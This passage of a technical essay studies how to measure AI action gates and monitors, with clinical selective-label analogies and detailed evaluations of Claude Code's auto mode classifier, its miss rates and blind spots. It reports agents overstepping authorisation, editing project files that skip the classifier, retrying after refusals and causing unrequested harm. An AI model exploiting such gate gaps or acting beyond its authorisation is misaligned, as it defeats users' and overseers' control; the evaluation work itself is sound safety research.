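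The alert is meant to prevent tests whose results are predictable. When a doctor orders a test, the model estimates the chance of an abnormal result. If that chance is, say, above 90% or below 10%, the doctor sees a suggestion not to order the test.

To simulate this, Corbin and colleagues deleted the results of the tests that would have triggered an alert, as if every doctor had complied. The AUROC on the remaining tests was up to 20% lower than the true value, although the models had not changed, because the deletions removed the tests the models could predict best and left the uncertain ones, as in the hard-case row of the table.

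A hospital that tracked the AUROC would see it fall soon after launch, and fall further the more often doctors followed the alerts. The hospital could then withdraw a tool that was working as intended. A calibration plot would not show this misleading decline, but it would have no points above 90% or below 10%, where the alert changes what doctors do.

### Withholding some alerts at random

Corbin and colleagues correct the estimate by withholding a random share of the alerts. When a score is extreme enough for an alert, the system withholds it with a known probability, such as 5%, and the doctor orders the test as usual. In the analysis, each of these tests counts as 1/0.05 = 20 tests, and each test that never qualified for an alert counts as one. This is inverse probability weighting, which Pinterest also uses for its prevalence estimates.

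Suppose doctors order 10,000 tests and the model scores 4,000 of them below 10%. If all the tests went ahead, 200 of those 4,000 would be abnormal, as would 3,000 of the other 6,000, so the true rate of abnormal results is 3,200 in 10,000, or 32%. If every score below 10% triggers an alert and doctors always cancel the test, only the other 6,000 tests have results and the rate appears to be 50%.

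With 5% withholding, about 200 of the low-scoring tests go ahead, and about 10 of them are abnormal. Multiplying both by 20 gives 4,000 tests and 200 abnormal results, so the estimated rate is again 32%. The 10 abnormal results also show that about 5% of low-scoring tests are abnormal, which can't be learned from the other 6,000 tests.

The estimate depends heavily on chance, because each abnormal result counts as 20. The number of abnormal results in the random sample has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1, so the estimate of 200 has a standard deviation of about 62. In general, with K abnormal results and a withholding rate of q, the standard deviation is √(K(1 − q)/q):

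| Alerts withheld | Extra tests | Abnormal results found | Weight of each | Estimate ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 2 | 100 | 200 ± 141 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 20 | 200 ± 62 |
| 20% | 800 | 40 | 5 | 200 ± 28 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 100 | 2 | 200 ± 14 |

Corbin and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with withholding rates from 1% to 99%. The weighted AUROC was right on average at every rate, but it varied more between runs as the rate fell.

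Doctors sometimes ignore an alert and order the test anyway, but those results are not a reliable substitute for results obtained by withholding alerts at random. Doctors probably ignore an alert when something about the patient worries them, and the record may not mention it. Corbin and colleagues therefore treat the result of any test ordered against an alert as missing, even though it is available. The hospital knows exactly how likely the random draw is to withhold an alert, but not how likely a doctor is to ignore one.

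Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* how much unrecorded reasons can matter. They trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The training patients had all had a catheter examination of the heart's arteries. The models' AUROCs were 0.74–0.77 among patients who had this examination. Among untested patients, the AUROCs for predicting serious cardiac events in the next 30 days were 0.38–0.48, worse than chance.

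The likely reason is that doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for the examination only when something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, is alarming, so a normal ECG can become a sign of disease among tested patients. The change of outcome can't fully explain the reversal, because models trained on types of heart attack that usually show on an ECG had AUROCs of 0.68–0.71 for the same events in untested patients.

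In a simulation of this process, Schubert and colleagues tried to correct the training data with weights. Weights estimated from the ECG alone left the AUROC at 0.378, the same as without weights. Weights based on the true testing probabilities, which also depended on the hidden evidence, raised it to 0.638. A random draw does not require knowing that evidence.

A hospital can also run a model without showing its alerts to anyone, so that no alert prevents the outcome it predicts. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a system that ran twelve models this way at Stanford. Their performance on new patients differed from estimates based on past records, which supports running a silent trial before launch. But once staff can see the alerts, the hospital again needs to withhold some at random to keep checking them.

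### Calibration drift in kidney injury models

Some declines are real. The term "calibration drift" was in use in medical prediction by 2017, when Davis, Lasko and colleagues published *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built seven models to predict which patients would develop a sudden kidney injury in hospital, using 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, and tested them on each of the next nine years.

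All seven models kept their discrimination, but all increasingly overstated the risk of kidney injury. The overstatement was strongly linked to changes in the injury rate, and the thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports that it grew as event rates declined. The size of the overstatement increased over time for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and neural network. These differences between models coincided with changes in how patients' characteristics related to injury.

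The kidney models did not exist when doctors treated the patients, so their predictions could not have affected care or hidden any outcomes. The drift came from the hospitals and patients. The models' AUROC held steady while their calibration changed, unlike the false decline in the laboratory example, where the AUROC falls and the calibration curve stays correct.

However, the two patterns do not always distinguish real drift from selection. Losing half of the positive outcomes leaves the AUROC unchanged and makes a model seem to overstate risk, just as a falling rate of illness does. Suppose a person watches an agent and interrupts half of the harmful actions that the gate lets through. If the interrupted actions drop out of the records, actions scored 2% will appear to cause harm about 1% of the time, and an operator could conclude that the agent had become safer.

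Some kinds of drift take more work to correct than others. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift, which one adjustment to the baseline risk can fix, from structural drift, which requires refitting the model. The effects of 15 of 37 risk factors differed significantly between periods. Yet when the researchers tested a model on later patients, only its baseline was off, apparently because the changes partly cancelled out. Changes in the effects of individual risk factors therefore don't prove that a model needs refitting.

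*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in active use at one large healthcare organisation, excluding any that had been retrained or given new thresholds. Calibration drifted in all four, often before discrimination changed detectably. The drift was more closely associated with missing or late input data than with changes in the patients. Missing inputs were visible immediately, but outcomes arrived too late to give the earliest warning. Because these systems could influence care, they may have caused some of the drift.

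An agent's operator could watch for similar signs, such as monitor calls that arrive without the conversation history. They show that the scores may have become unreliable, but not how far off the scores are or in which direction.

### What a gate can't learn from accepted actions

The laboratory alert hides outcomes at both ends of the score range. A gate hides them only above its threshold, so the operator can discover that it allowed a dangerous action but not that it blocked a safe one. Suppose an update triples a monitor's scores for database queries from 0.5% to 1.5%, although their true risk is still 0.5%. A gate with a 1% threshold now blocks all of them, so the operator has no outcomes that would show the new scores are too high. If the update had instead cut the scores of dangerous actions to a third, some of those actions would run and the operator would eventually see the damage.

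Recalibration also lacks outcomes for blocked actions. Platt scaling fitted to accepted actions extrapolates its curve above the threshold, and isotonic regression has no data there for placing its steps. A user's complaint about a blocked action does not establish that the action would have been harmless. Similarly, developers who evaluate a coding agent's monitor only on actions that an earlier filter selected don't learn its error rates on the rest.

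Repeated retraining can make the error worse. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that it can lead as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows, even if the population never changes. In a lending version of their example, every applicant would repay, and nine in ten are of one type. The model has a single setting, which can't be negative. Raising it lowers the majority's scores and raises the minority's. With complete outcomes, the best setting is zero, and the lender accepts everyone. If the lender starts with any higher setting, it lends only to the minority and sees all of them repay, so retraining pushes the setting to its maximum. The lender never learns that the other 90% would repay too, because it never lends to them.

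Valdrighi and colleagues suggest training on the worst plausible outcomes for rejected cases. In their lending experiments, this performed nearly as well as training on complete outcomes. How well the method works depends on how narrow a range of outcomes the lender can justify. The widest range for a gate is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, the gate runs 9,800, and 20 of these cause harm. The base rate of harm is then between 0.2%, if none of the 200 blocked actions would have caused harm, and 2.2%, if all of them would have. Data on more accepted actions would not narrow that range, but outcomes for some of the blocked ones would.

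### Which blocked actions to release

An operator can't randomly release every kind of blocked action at the same 5% rate, because releasing some of them could delete a database, whereas skipping a laboratory alert leads to a blood test that the doctor wanted anyway.

With the earlier losses of 1 for blocking a harmless action and 99 for running a harmful one, the expected loss from releasing an action with a true risk of p is 100p − 1 higher than from blocking it. The difference is 2 at a risk of 3% and 49 at 50%. Releasing ten actions just above a 1% threshold, at up to 3% risk each, might therefore add as much loss as 20 needless blocks, while releasing ten at 50% would add as much as 490. Releases just above the threshold also help in setting it, because their outcomes show whether the gate could safely be a little looser.

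The damage an action could do matters as much as its score. Good candidates for release include edits to files under version control, packages installed in a disposable container, and deletions of data the operator has just backed up. Sending data to an outside address is a poor candidate because nobody can take the data back. Anything an organisation forbids by a fixed rule should stay blocked.

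*Hidden Tails* (2026) takes a more formal approach to tail risk, the risk of worst-case losses. It calculates how much revealing each hidden outcome would narrow the range of possible risks, then ranks the outcomes by how much they narrow it per unit of cost. An operator could set release rates accordingly, perhaps 10% for reversible actions just above the threshold and 1% for riskier ones, and weight the released actions by 10 and 100 respectively. But a single harmful action in the riskier group would then change the estimate a lot.

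The estimate doesn't cover kinds of action that have no chance of release. Suppose a monitor assigns a 5% probability of harm to a group of file edits, and 2% of those released turn out harmful. Blocked payments with the same score could be harmful 10% of the time, because the monitor may overstate the risk of edits and understate that of payments.

If the agent can resubmit a blocked command and get a new random draw each time, a 5% release rate will let the command through within 20 tries about 64% of the time. Keeping the same draw for the whole task prevents this. The operator should also exclude from the random sample any action that a reviewer approved after a block, for the same reason that Corbin and colleagues discard tests ordered against an alert. The reviewer presumably approved the actions that looked safe, perhaps after reading messages that the monitor did not receive.

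### Sandboxed runs and human judgement

If an action is too dangerous to release, an operator can run the command in an isolated copy of the system, or let the agent continue there from a snapshot taken at the refusal. The copy can show which files the command would delete and which addresses it would contact, but not whether a colleague still needed the files. If the operator runs every blocked action this way, the results need no weights.

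A copy of the system can make a dangerous command look safe if it lacks a password or server the command needs, because the command then fails and does no damage. Recording that result as "harmless" would repeat a mistake that *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies in medicine. There, patients who never had a diagnostic test count as healthy, and some groups are tested less often than others, so a model trained on the records can amplify the bias. Accepted actions carry the same risk if the operator treats the absence of a complaint as proof that no harm occurred, since a team that rarely reports damage would then appear to have a safer agent.

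People can also estimate what a blocked action would have done. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this approach with 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or another fatal condition had intervened. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery.

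A model trained only on patients with known outcomes had an AUROC of 0.882 on such patients. For the other patients, its predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points. A version trained to match the experts closely reduced that gap to 5 points and had almost the same AUROC, 0.884. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, was 0.407 on patients with known outcomes, compared with 0.116 for the first model. It had lowered the predicted chance of recovery for nearly everyone, including patients who did recover.

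The AUROC could not reveal either problem because it depends only on how the probabilities rank cases, not on their size. Shen and colleagues treat the expert estimates as imperfect references and report agreement with them separately from accuracy on known outcomes. This is sensible because the experts may share the pessimism that led the original doctors to stop treatment. Reviewers of blocked actions could similarly overestimate the harm from an unfamiliar command, as the monitor may have.

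Unlike the doctors, an operator can test such judgements. Reviewers could estimate the probability of harm for every blocked action before the random draw decides which ones run. The outcomes of the released actions would then show how often harm follows when reviewers say 5%, and the operator could correct the reviewers' estimates for similar actions that stayed blocked. For payments, data transfers and other actions that are never released, the operator would still have to assume that the estimates are accurate.

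## Claude Code's auto mode, an action gate in wide use

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Its auto mode is an action gate, and since August 2026 many developers have had it on by default. Anthropic has published error rates for the gate, and two independent groups have tested it. The share of harmful actions it missed ranges from about 6% to 81% across tests, mainly because the tests used different actions and definitions of harm.

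### Three tiers and two stages

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most edits and commands. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and built auto mode partly because people who approve so many prompts stop reading them. Auto mode sorts each proposed action into one of three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule set by the user, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script.
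2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model that acts as the monitor. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier has two stages. The first outputs a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "no", the action runs. If it is "yes", the second stage reconsiders the same input with written reasoning and makes the final decision. The second stage can only turn a block into an approval, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses.

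Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because the agent could use them to sway the classifier toward approving an action, and the results because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier often can't check facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

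### Verdicts without probabilities

Auto mode outputs verdicts rather than probabilities. When it blocks an action, the user usually sees the name of the rule that matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". The probability of the first stage's single token could be turned into a harm score, as with a guard model. But Anthropic has published no such scores, so an operator can't draw a reliability diagram or lower a threshold slightly.

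Operators instead adjust the gate by writing rules in ordinary prose. Anthropic describes an order of precedence in which hard-deny rules always block, while soft-deny rules block unless an exception applies or the user has asked for that exact action. For example, asking the agent to force-push a particular branch authorises it to overwrite that branch's history on a shared server, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not.

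A verdict can still be treated as a score with two values, "allow" and "block". Each value has a harm rate, and both rates can drift.

### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. At the time, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. Max plan subscribers could use it from 16 April, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*, and it became generally available on 10 July.

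Auto mode became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An update to that post on 22 October announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, newer releases of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as scripted runs and organisations with settings for US health-privacy law.

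The spread of auto mode could change the base rate of harm. Anthropic first intended auto mode for people who would otherwise have turned off all permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. It now also covers people who never chose it, and their projects and habits may differ from those of the original users.

### The first evaluation

When Anthropic described the design, it also reported three tests:

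| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real attempts by an agent to solve a user's problem.

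The 17% is about 9 misses in 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but it applies only to the kinds of leak that Anthropic generated.

Neither interval covers errors in how the test sets were built. Anthropic used the 52 actions to tune the first stage and to choose the classifier's inputs, so the miss rate on new actions is probably somewhat higher.

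Anthropic also doesn't explain how it determined that the 10,000 real calls were harmless. If it only assumed this, some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct. For example, if 0.1% of the calls were harmful, about 8 of the blocks would have been correct.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

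### How the 52 actions came to light

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

The set therefore leaves out any harmful action that an employee approved without reading and nobody discovered later. It probably also leaves out cases such as a password that ended up in a log file, or a colleague's lost data that nobody traced back to the agent. The denied actions never ran, so their labels are based on judgement rather than outcomes. Hospital alerts have the same problem, known as selective labels.

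If the harms that people overlook are also harder for the classifier to catch, the 17% figure understates its miss rate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions, 60 of them obvious and 40 subtle. Employees notice 54 of the obvious ones and 4 of the subtle ones. If the classifier misses 14% of obvious harms and 60% of subtle ones, it misses about 10 of the 58 that employees noticed, or 17%. It misses about 32 of the full 100.

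### What the error rates imply in use

How many harmful actions get through also depends on the base rate, which Anthropic hasn't published. The table applies the 17% and 0.4% to 100,000 actions that reach the classifier:

| Base rate | Harmful actions that pass | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Harm rate among allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
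| 0.01% | 2 | 8 | 400 | 2% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 17 | 83 | 400 | 17% | 0.017% |
| 1% | 170 | 830 | 396 | 68% | 0.17% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, 100 of every 100,000 actions are harmful. The classifier blocks 83 of these and about 400 (0.4%) of the 99,900 harmless actions, so 83 of its 483 blocks, or 17%, are correct. The match with the 17% miss rate is a coincidence. Given the confidence interval for the miss rate, between 9 and 30 of the 100 harmful actions could pass.

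The share of harmful actions among those blocked, and among those allowed, therefore changes with the base rate of harm, as it does under any label shift. A "block" verdict multiplies the prior odds of harm by 0.83/0.004, or about 208, and an "allow" verdict multiplies them by 0.17/0.996, or about 0.17.

The base rate also determines whether the second stage is worth having. With the earlier losses of 1 for blocking a harmless action and 99 for running a harmful one, the total losses per 100,000 actions are:

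| Base rate | No gate | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,145 | 2,083 |
| 1% | 99,000 | 14,949 | 17,226 |

When less than about 0.8% of actions are harmful, adding the second stage lowers the loss because it prevents enough needless blocks to outweigh the extra misses. Above that rate, the first stage alone has a lower loss. The crossover is uncertain because the miss rates come from only 52 actions, and it would be lower if harmful actions did more damage.

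The number of blocked actions does not reveal the base rate of harmful ones. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if each session had about 26 classified actions, a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce the same figure with no harmful actions (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%).

### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

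Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier. Its published totals imply this table:

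| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Test sets built from harms that people notice may understate a classifier's miss rate, and the table provides some evidence of this. The classifier missed 4% of the commands that testers caught (6 of 143) but 12% of those that testers approved (110 of 910). If Anthropic had tested it only on the commands that testers caught, the measured miss rate would have been 4% instead of the overall 11%. The set of 52 overeager actions could have a similar bias, though not necessarily of the same size.

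The comparison probably favors the classifier. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. The classifier had an easier task than in real sessions, because a planted command has no connection to what the user asked for, and the classifier's known weakness is with actions that the user seems to have approved. Anthropic does not report false alarms for either side, so the study measures only how much harm each caught.

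### Harm among flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For example, deleting rows from a production database that real customers depend on has a severity of 7 out of 10.

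Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of the manual ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones involved harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly asked for. Anthropic found that the rate was lower in auto mode at every severity it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. To compare the two modes, one also needs to know how often the pipeline flags each:

share of sessions flagged and harmful = share flagged × harm rate among flagged sessions.

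Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline finds serious harm in 60 sessions per mode. If it flags 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode. These are the published percentages, yet both modes have the same rate of detected harm. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of detected harm. If it flagged them less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest.

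Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions. The rates could well differ, because auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the pipeline more actions to flag. If the pipeline also flags attempts that the classifier blocks, auto mode would add flagged sessions in which no harm occurred. Both percentages exclude harmful sessions that the pipeline never flags.

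Developers' choice of mode may also skew the comparison. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Developers who follow this advice use manual mode where production-level harm is most likely, which could raise manual mode's harm rate even if their reviews work well. A fairer comparison would randomly assign similar sessions to each mode and grade a random sample of all the sessions.

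### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026, soon after its launch. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four routine jobs: cancelling computing jobs, cleaning up stored files, deleting old code branches and restarting services. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but leaves details such as the exact targets vague. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many targets they involve and how risky the environment is.

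For every prompt, Ji and colleagues listed in advance which items the agent was authorised to change and which it had to leave alone. They counted an action as harmful if it went beyond the authorised items. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81.0% of the harmful ones (95% confidence interval 73.8–87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones.

The published rates imply these counts:

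| | Harmful, allowed | Harmful, blocked | Harmless, allowed | Harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 actions sent to the classifier | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All 253 actions | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

### Why the miss rates are so far apart

Actions that skipped the classifier explain part of the gap between 17% and 81%. Each test environment kept its records, such as a list of running jobs, in files inside the project directory. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting an object, it often edited the file directly, which had the same effect. The second tier allows such edits without a check. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Without them, the miss rate falls to 64 of 91, or 70.3%.

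The agent used the most convenient tool available and, as Ji and colleagues point out, wasn't trying to evade the gate. The same thing could happen in any project where editing a file changes a live system, which is common when teams manage servers through configuration files. The arithmetic for 100,000 classified actions does not include this kind of harm.

The mix of tasks probably explains much of the rest. AmPermBench concentrates on vague authorisation, the weakness Anthropic had found in the classifier's misses. The classifier rarely flagged a command that deleted one named branch belonging to a colleague, but was more likely to flag one that deleted many branches. It often could not determine who owned the branch because it did not see the results of the agent's earlier commands.

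Both miss rates could be correct for the kinds of action they were measured on. If one in ten harmful actions in normal use resembled those in AmPermBench and the rest resembled the set of 52, the overall miss rate would be about 23% (0.1 × 81% + 0.9 × 17%). If half resembled those in AmPermBench, it would be 49%. For this reason, Ji and colleagues warn against applying their figures to production traffic.

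AmPermBench also counts every change to an unauthorised item, including small ones that an employee might never notice or report, while Anthropic's set contains only actions that someone thought worth denying or flagging. A language model applied the AmPermBench labels, but labelling mistakes are unlikely to be a major factor. The model agreed well with a human annotator on a sample of 50 actions, and reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

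The false positive rates differ for similar reasons. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of harmless actions in low-risk environments and 34.8% in high-risk ones, where it often stopped authorised restarts of production services. The agent then retried, and each blocked retry counted as another false positive. Presumably few of the 10,000 calls in Anthropic's sample were this contentious.

### Calls that no task needs

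In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a broader measurement of how many unnecessary actions a gate would allow if the agent proposed them. They took 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking work, and generated tool calls that the tasks did not require. If a user asks the agent to update a rent payment, for example, one unnecessary call checks the account balance and another sends money to a stranger. Their score weights each call from 1 to 27 by how far its effects reach and whether they can be undone.

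Auto mode allowed 30% of the unnecessary calls by weight, the most of the five systems tested. The other four allowed between 8% and 13% in their standard configurations. But auto mode also refused the fewest legitimate calls. It refused 4 to 8 of the 316 calls that the agent was entitled to make for its tasks (1.3% to 2.5%), while the others refused between 5% and 40% of them. This suggests that Anthropic set the gate to be more permissive, not simply that its classifier is worse at telling the two kinds of call apart.

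An unnecessary call can be harmless, so the 30% is not a miss rate for harmful calls. Auto mode's test set was also smaller than the others' because the researchers could test it only inside Claude Code, where the agent did not always propose the call they wanted.

To make the agent propose a particular call, Sharma and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt, the developer's text that comes before the conversation. When they put it in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, apparently because it treated the instruction as the user's consent. Whether it allows an action therefore depends heavily on the wording of the request, so the same command can have different harm rates for users who give detailed instructions and users who don't.

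### A gate that has changed since its tests

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and by late November its default model was Claude Sonnet 5. It now also receives the project's written instructions and, before commands that could discard unsaved work, a report on whether any exists. In March, Anthropic's examples of blocked actions included pushing code directly to the main branch, which the default rules now allow.

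Changes like these can alter both the miss rate and what counts as a miss. A test set from March that labels a push to the main branch as harmful would now count an intended approval as an error. Anthropic's August post doesn't repeat the test on overeager actions, so there is no published figure to compare with the 17%.

At least one update appears to have helped. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context about the code it was protecting. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

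A different test with attackers provides less evidence about the classifier. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so we would expect fewer than one success in 720 attempts even without a gate.

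The gap that Ji and colleagues found is still partly open. Most edits inside the working directory still skip the classifier, although it now checks for some dangerous changes, such as one that would send a password to an outside server, when the agent commits or pushes them. An operator can have the classifier review nearly all shell commands, including those that match a narrow rule, but that setting does not cover file edits.

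Users of recent versions can also choose the classifier's model, which would let an operator keep it fixed between tests. The choice applies only when Claude Code itself sends actions to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions instead.

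## Gates that let the agent try again after a refusal

When a gate such as auto mode allows retries, the harm it lets through depends on both the monitor's accuracy and what the agent does after a refusal. In the earlier calculation with five independent tries, retrying nearly tripled the share of dangerous tasks among those that passed. The increase may be larger or smaller with real agents, because after a refusal they can give up, find a safer route or reword the same command.

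### What a log without refusals can show

An operator who plans to add a gate often has a log of the agent running without one. *agent-risk* applies the new gate's rule to the scores in such a log. If no score in an episode (one recorded run of a task) exceeds the threshold, the gate would have changed nothing and the recorded outcome stands. If the gate ends the episode at the first score above the threshold, the log is still enough, because the operator can count the task as failed and include any harm the agent did before the stop.

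Suppose a gate allows retries and has a threshold of 0.94, and a logged episode has four actions with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The gate would refuse the third action. In the log, the third action ran before the fourth, so the fourth is not evidence of what the agent would do after a refusal.

More logs from runs without a gate can't show how an agent will act after a refusal. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves this with two systems that produce identical logs without a gate and whose monitors separate harmful actions from harmless ones equally well. After a refusal at the first step, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No method that uses only those logs and the monitor scores can tell the two systems apart.

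The log does limit how high or low the harm rate could be. In a log of 100 episodes, for example, there might be 60 in which no score exceeds the threshold, 6 of them harmful. The gate would refuse an action in the other 40, and in 10 of these the agent had already done harm before that action. The harm rate with the gate would then be between 16%, if the agent always gave up after a refusal, and 46%, if it always went on to do harm.

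That range gets wider as tasks get longer, because more episodes contain a refusal. In a log of 600 episodes of up to 40 steps each, *agent-risk* found a range of 1.8–3.0% for the harm rate over the first step and 4.3–47.3% over all 40.

### Running only what follows a refusal

To narrow the range, *agent-risk* saves a copy of the sandbox before risky steps in the original run. The operator can later restore the copy from just before a refused action, tell the agent that the gate refused it, and let the agent continue with the gate on. For the 100 episodes above, the estimate works like this:

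1. Replay the gate's rule over the log and find the first refusal in each episode.
2. Count the harmful episodes among the 60 with no refusal. There are 6.
3. Count the episodes where harm came before the first refusal. There are 10.
4. Restore the remaining 30 episodes at the refusal and let the agent continue. Suppose 6 of them end in harm.
5. Add these up. The estimated harm rate is (6 + 10 + 6)/100, or 22%.

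The operator could also rerun a random 10 of the 30. If 2 of them ended in harm, the estimate would again be 22%, but with more sampling error. To estimate how many tasks succeed, the operator would need to rerun the 10 episodes with earlier harm too, because the agent might still finish those tasks.

The method assumes that nothing else about the system changes and that the agent doesn't know about the gate until the gate first refuses an action. The second assumption can fail easily. In a paired test on 400 tasks, a gate ended 181 episodes when the prompt mentioned it and 153 when the prompt didn't, although 10 episodes were harmful in each case.

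Restored runs also have to behave like live ones. If the harm rate in restored runs is off by 5 percentage points and 30% of episodes need rerunning, the overall estimate is off by at most 1.5 points. The researchers checked that the restored files matched the originals. That check would not be enough for an agent that also changes data on remote servers.

### Two gates from one log

The main experiment used 7,200 episodes in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on coding tasks in a sandbox without a gate. An episode counted as harmful if the agent accessed the network, gained extra privileges, or changed or destroyed files outside its working folders. By this definition, 34% of episodes were harmful, although nobody had told the agent to cause harm.

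The researchers then assessed two gates that each allowed two retries. The looser gate would have refused an action in 1,032 episodes (14%) and the stricter one in 2,929 (41%). They could use the same log for both because the system had saved a copy before every action that scored above a low cutoff, regardless of what either gate would have done. It saved 16,456 copies, but 6,332 would have been enough to estimate harm at any threshold in the range, because a threshold gate's first refusal in an episode can only be of an action that scores higher than all earlier ones.

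The monitor's scores were far from calibrated. The stricter gate refused an action only if its score was within about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of 1, which in a calibrated monitor would mean that harm was almost certain. Yet the published rates imply that about 29% of the episodes in which it would have refused an action were harmless in the log. The method still works because it uses the scores only to find the refusals and then measures harm directly.

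For the stricter gate, 4,271 episodes had no refusal, and 387 of them were harmful. In another 92, the first refusal came at the last permitted step, so there was nothing to rerun, and 23 of these were already harmful. The researchers reran the other 2,837 from the refusal, and 730 ended up harmful, including those with earlier harm. The estimated harm rate is therefore

(387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 ≈ 15.8%.

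The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results of live runs with each gate. They also tested three simpler ways to read the log:

| Method | Harm rate, looser gate | Harm rate, stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Treat each refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
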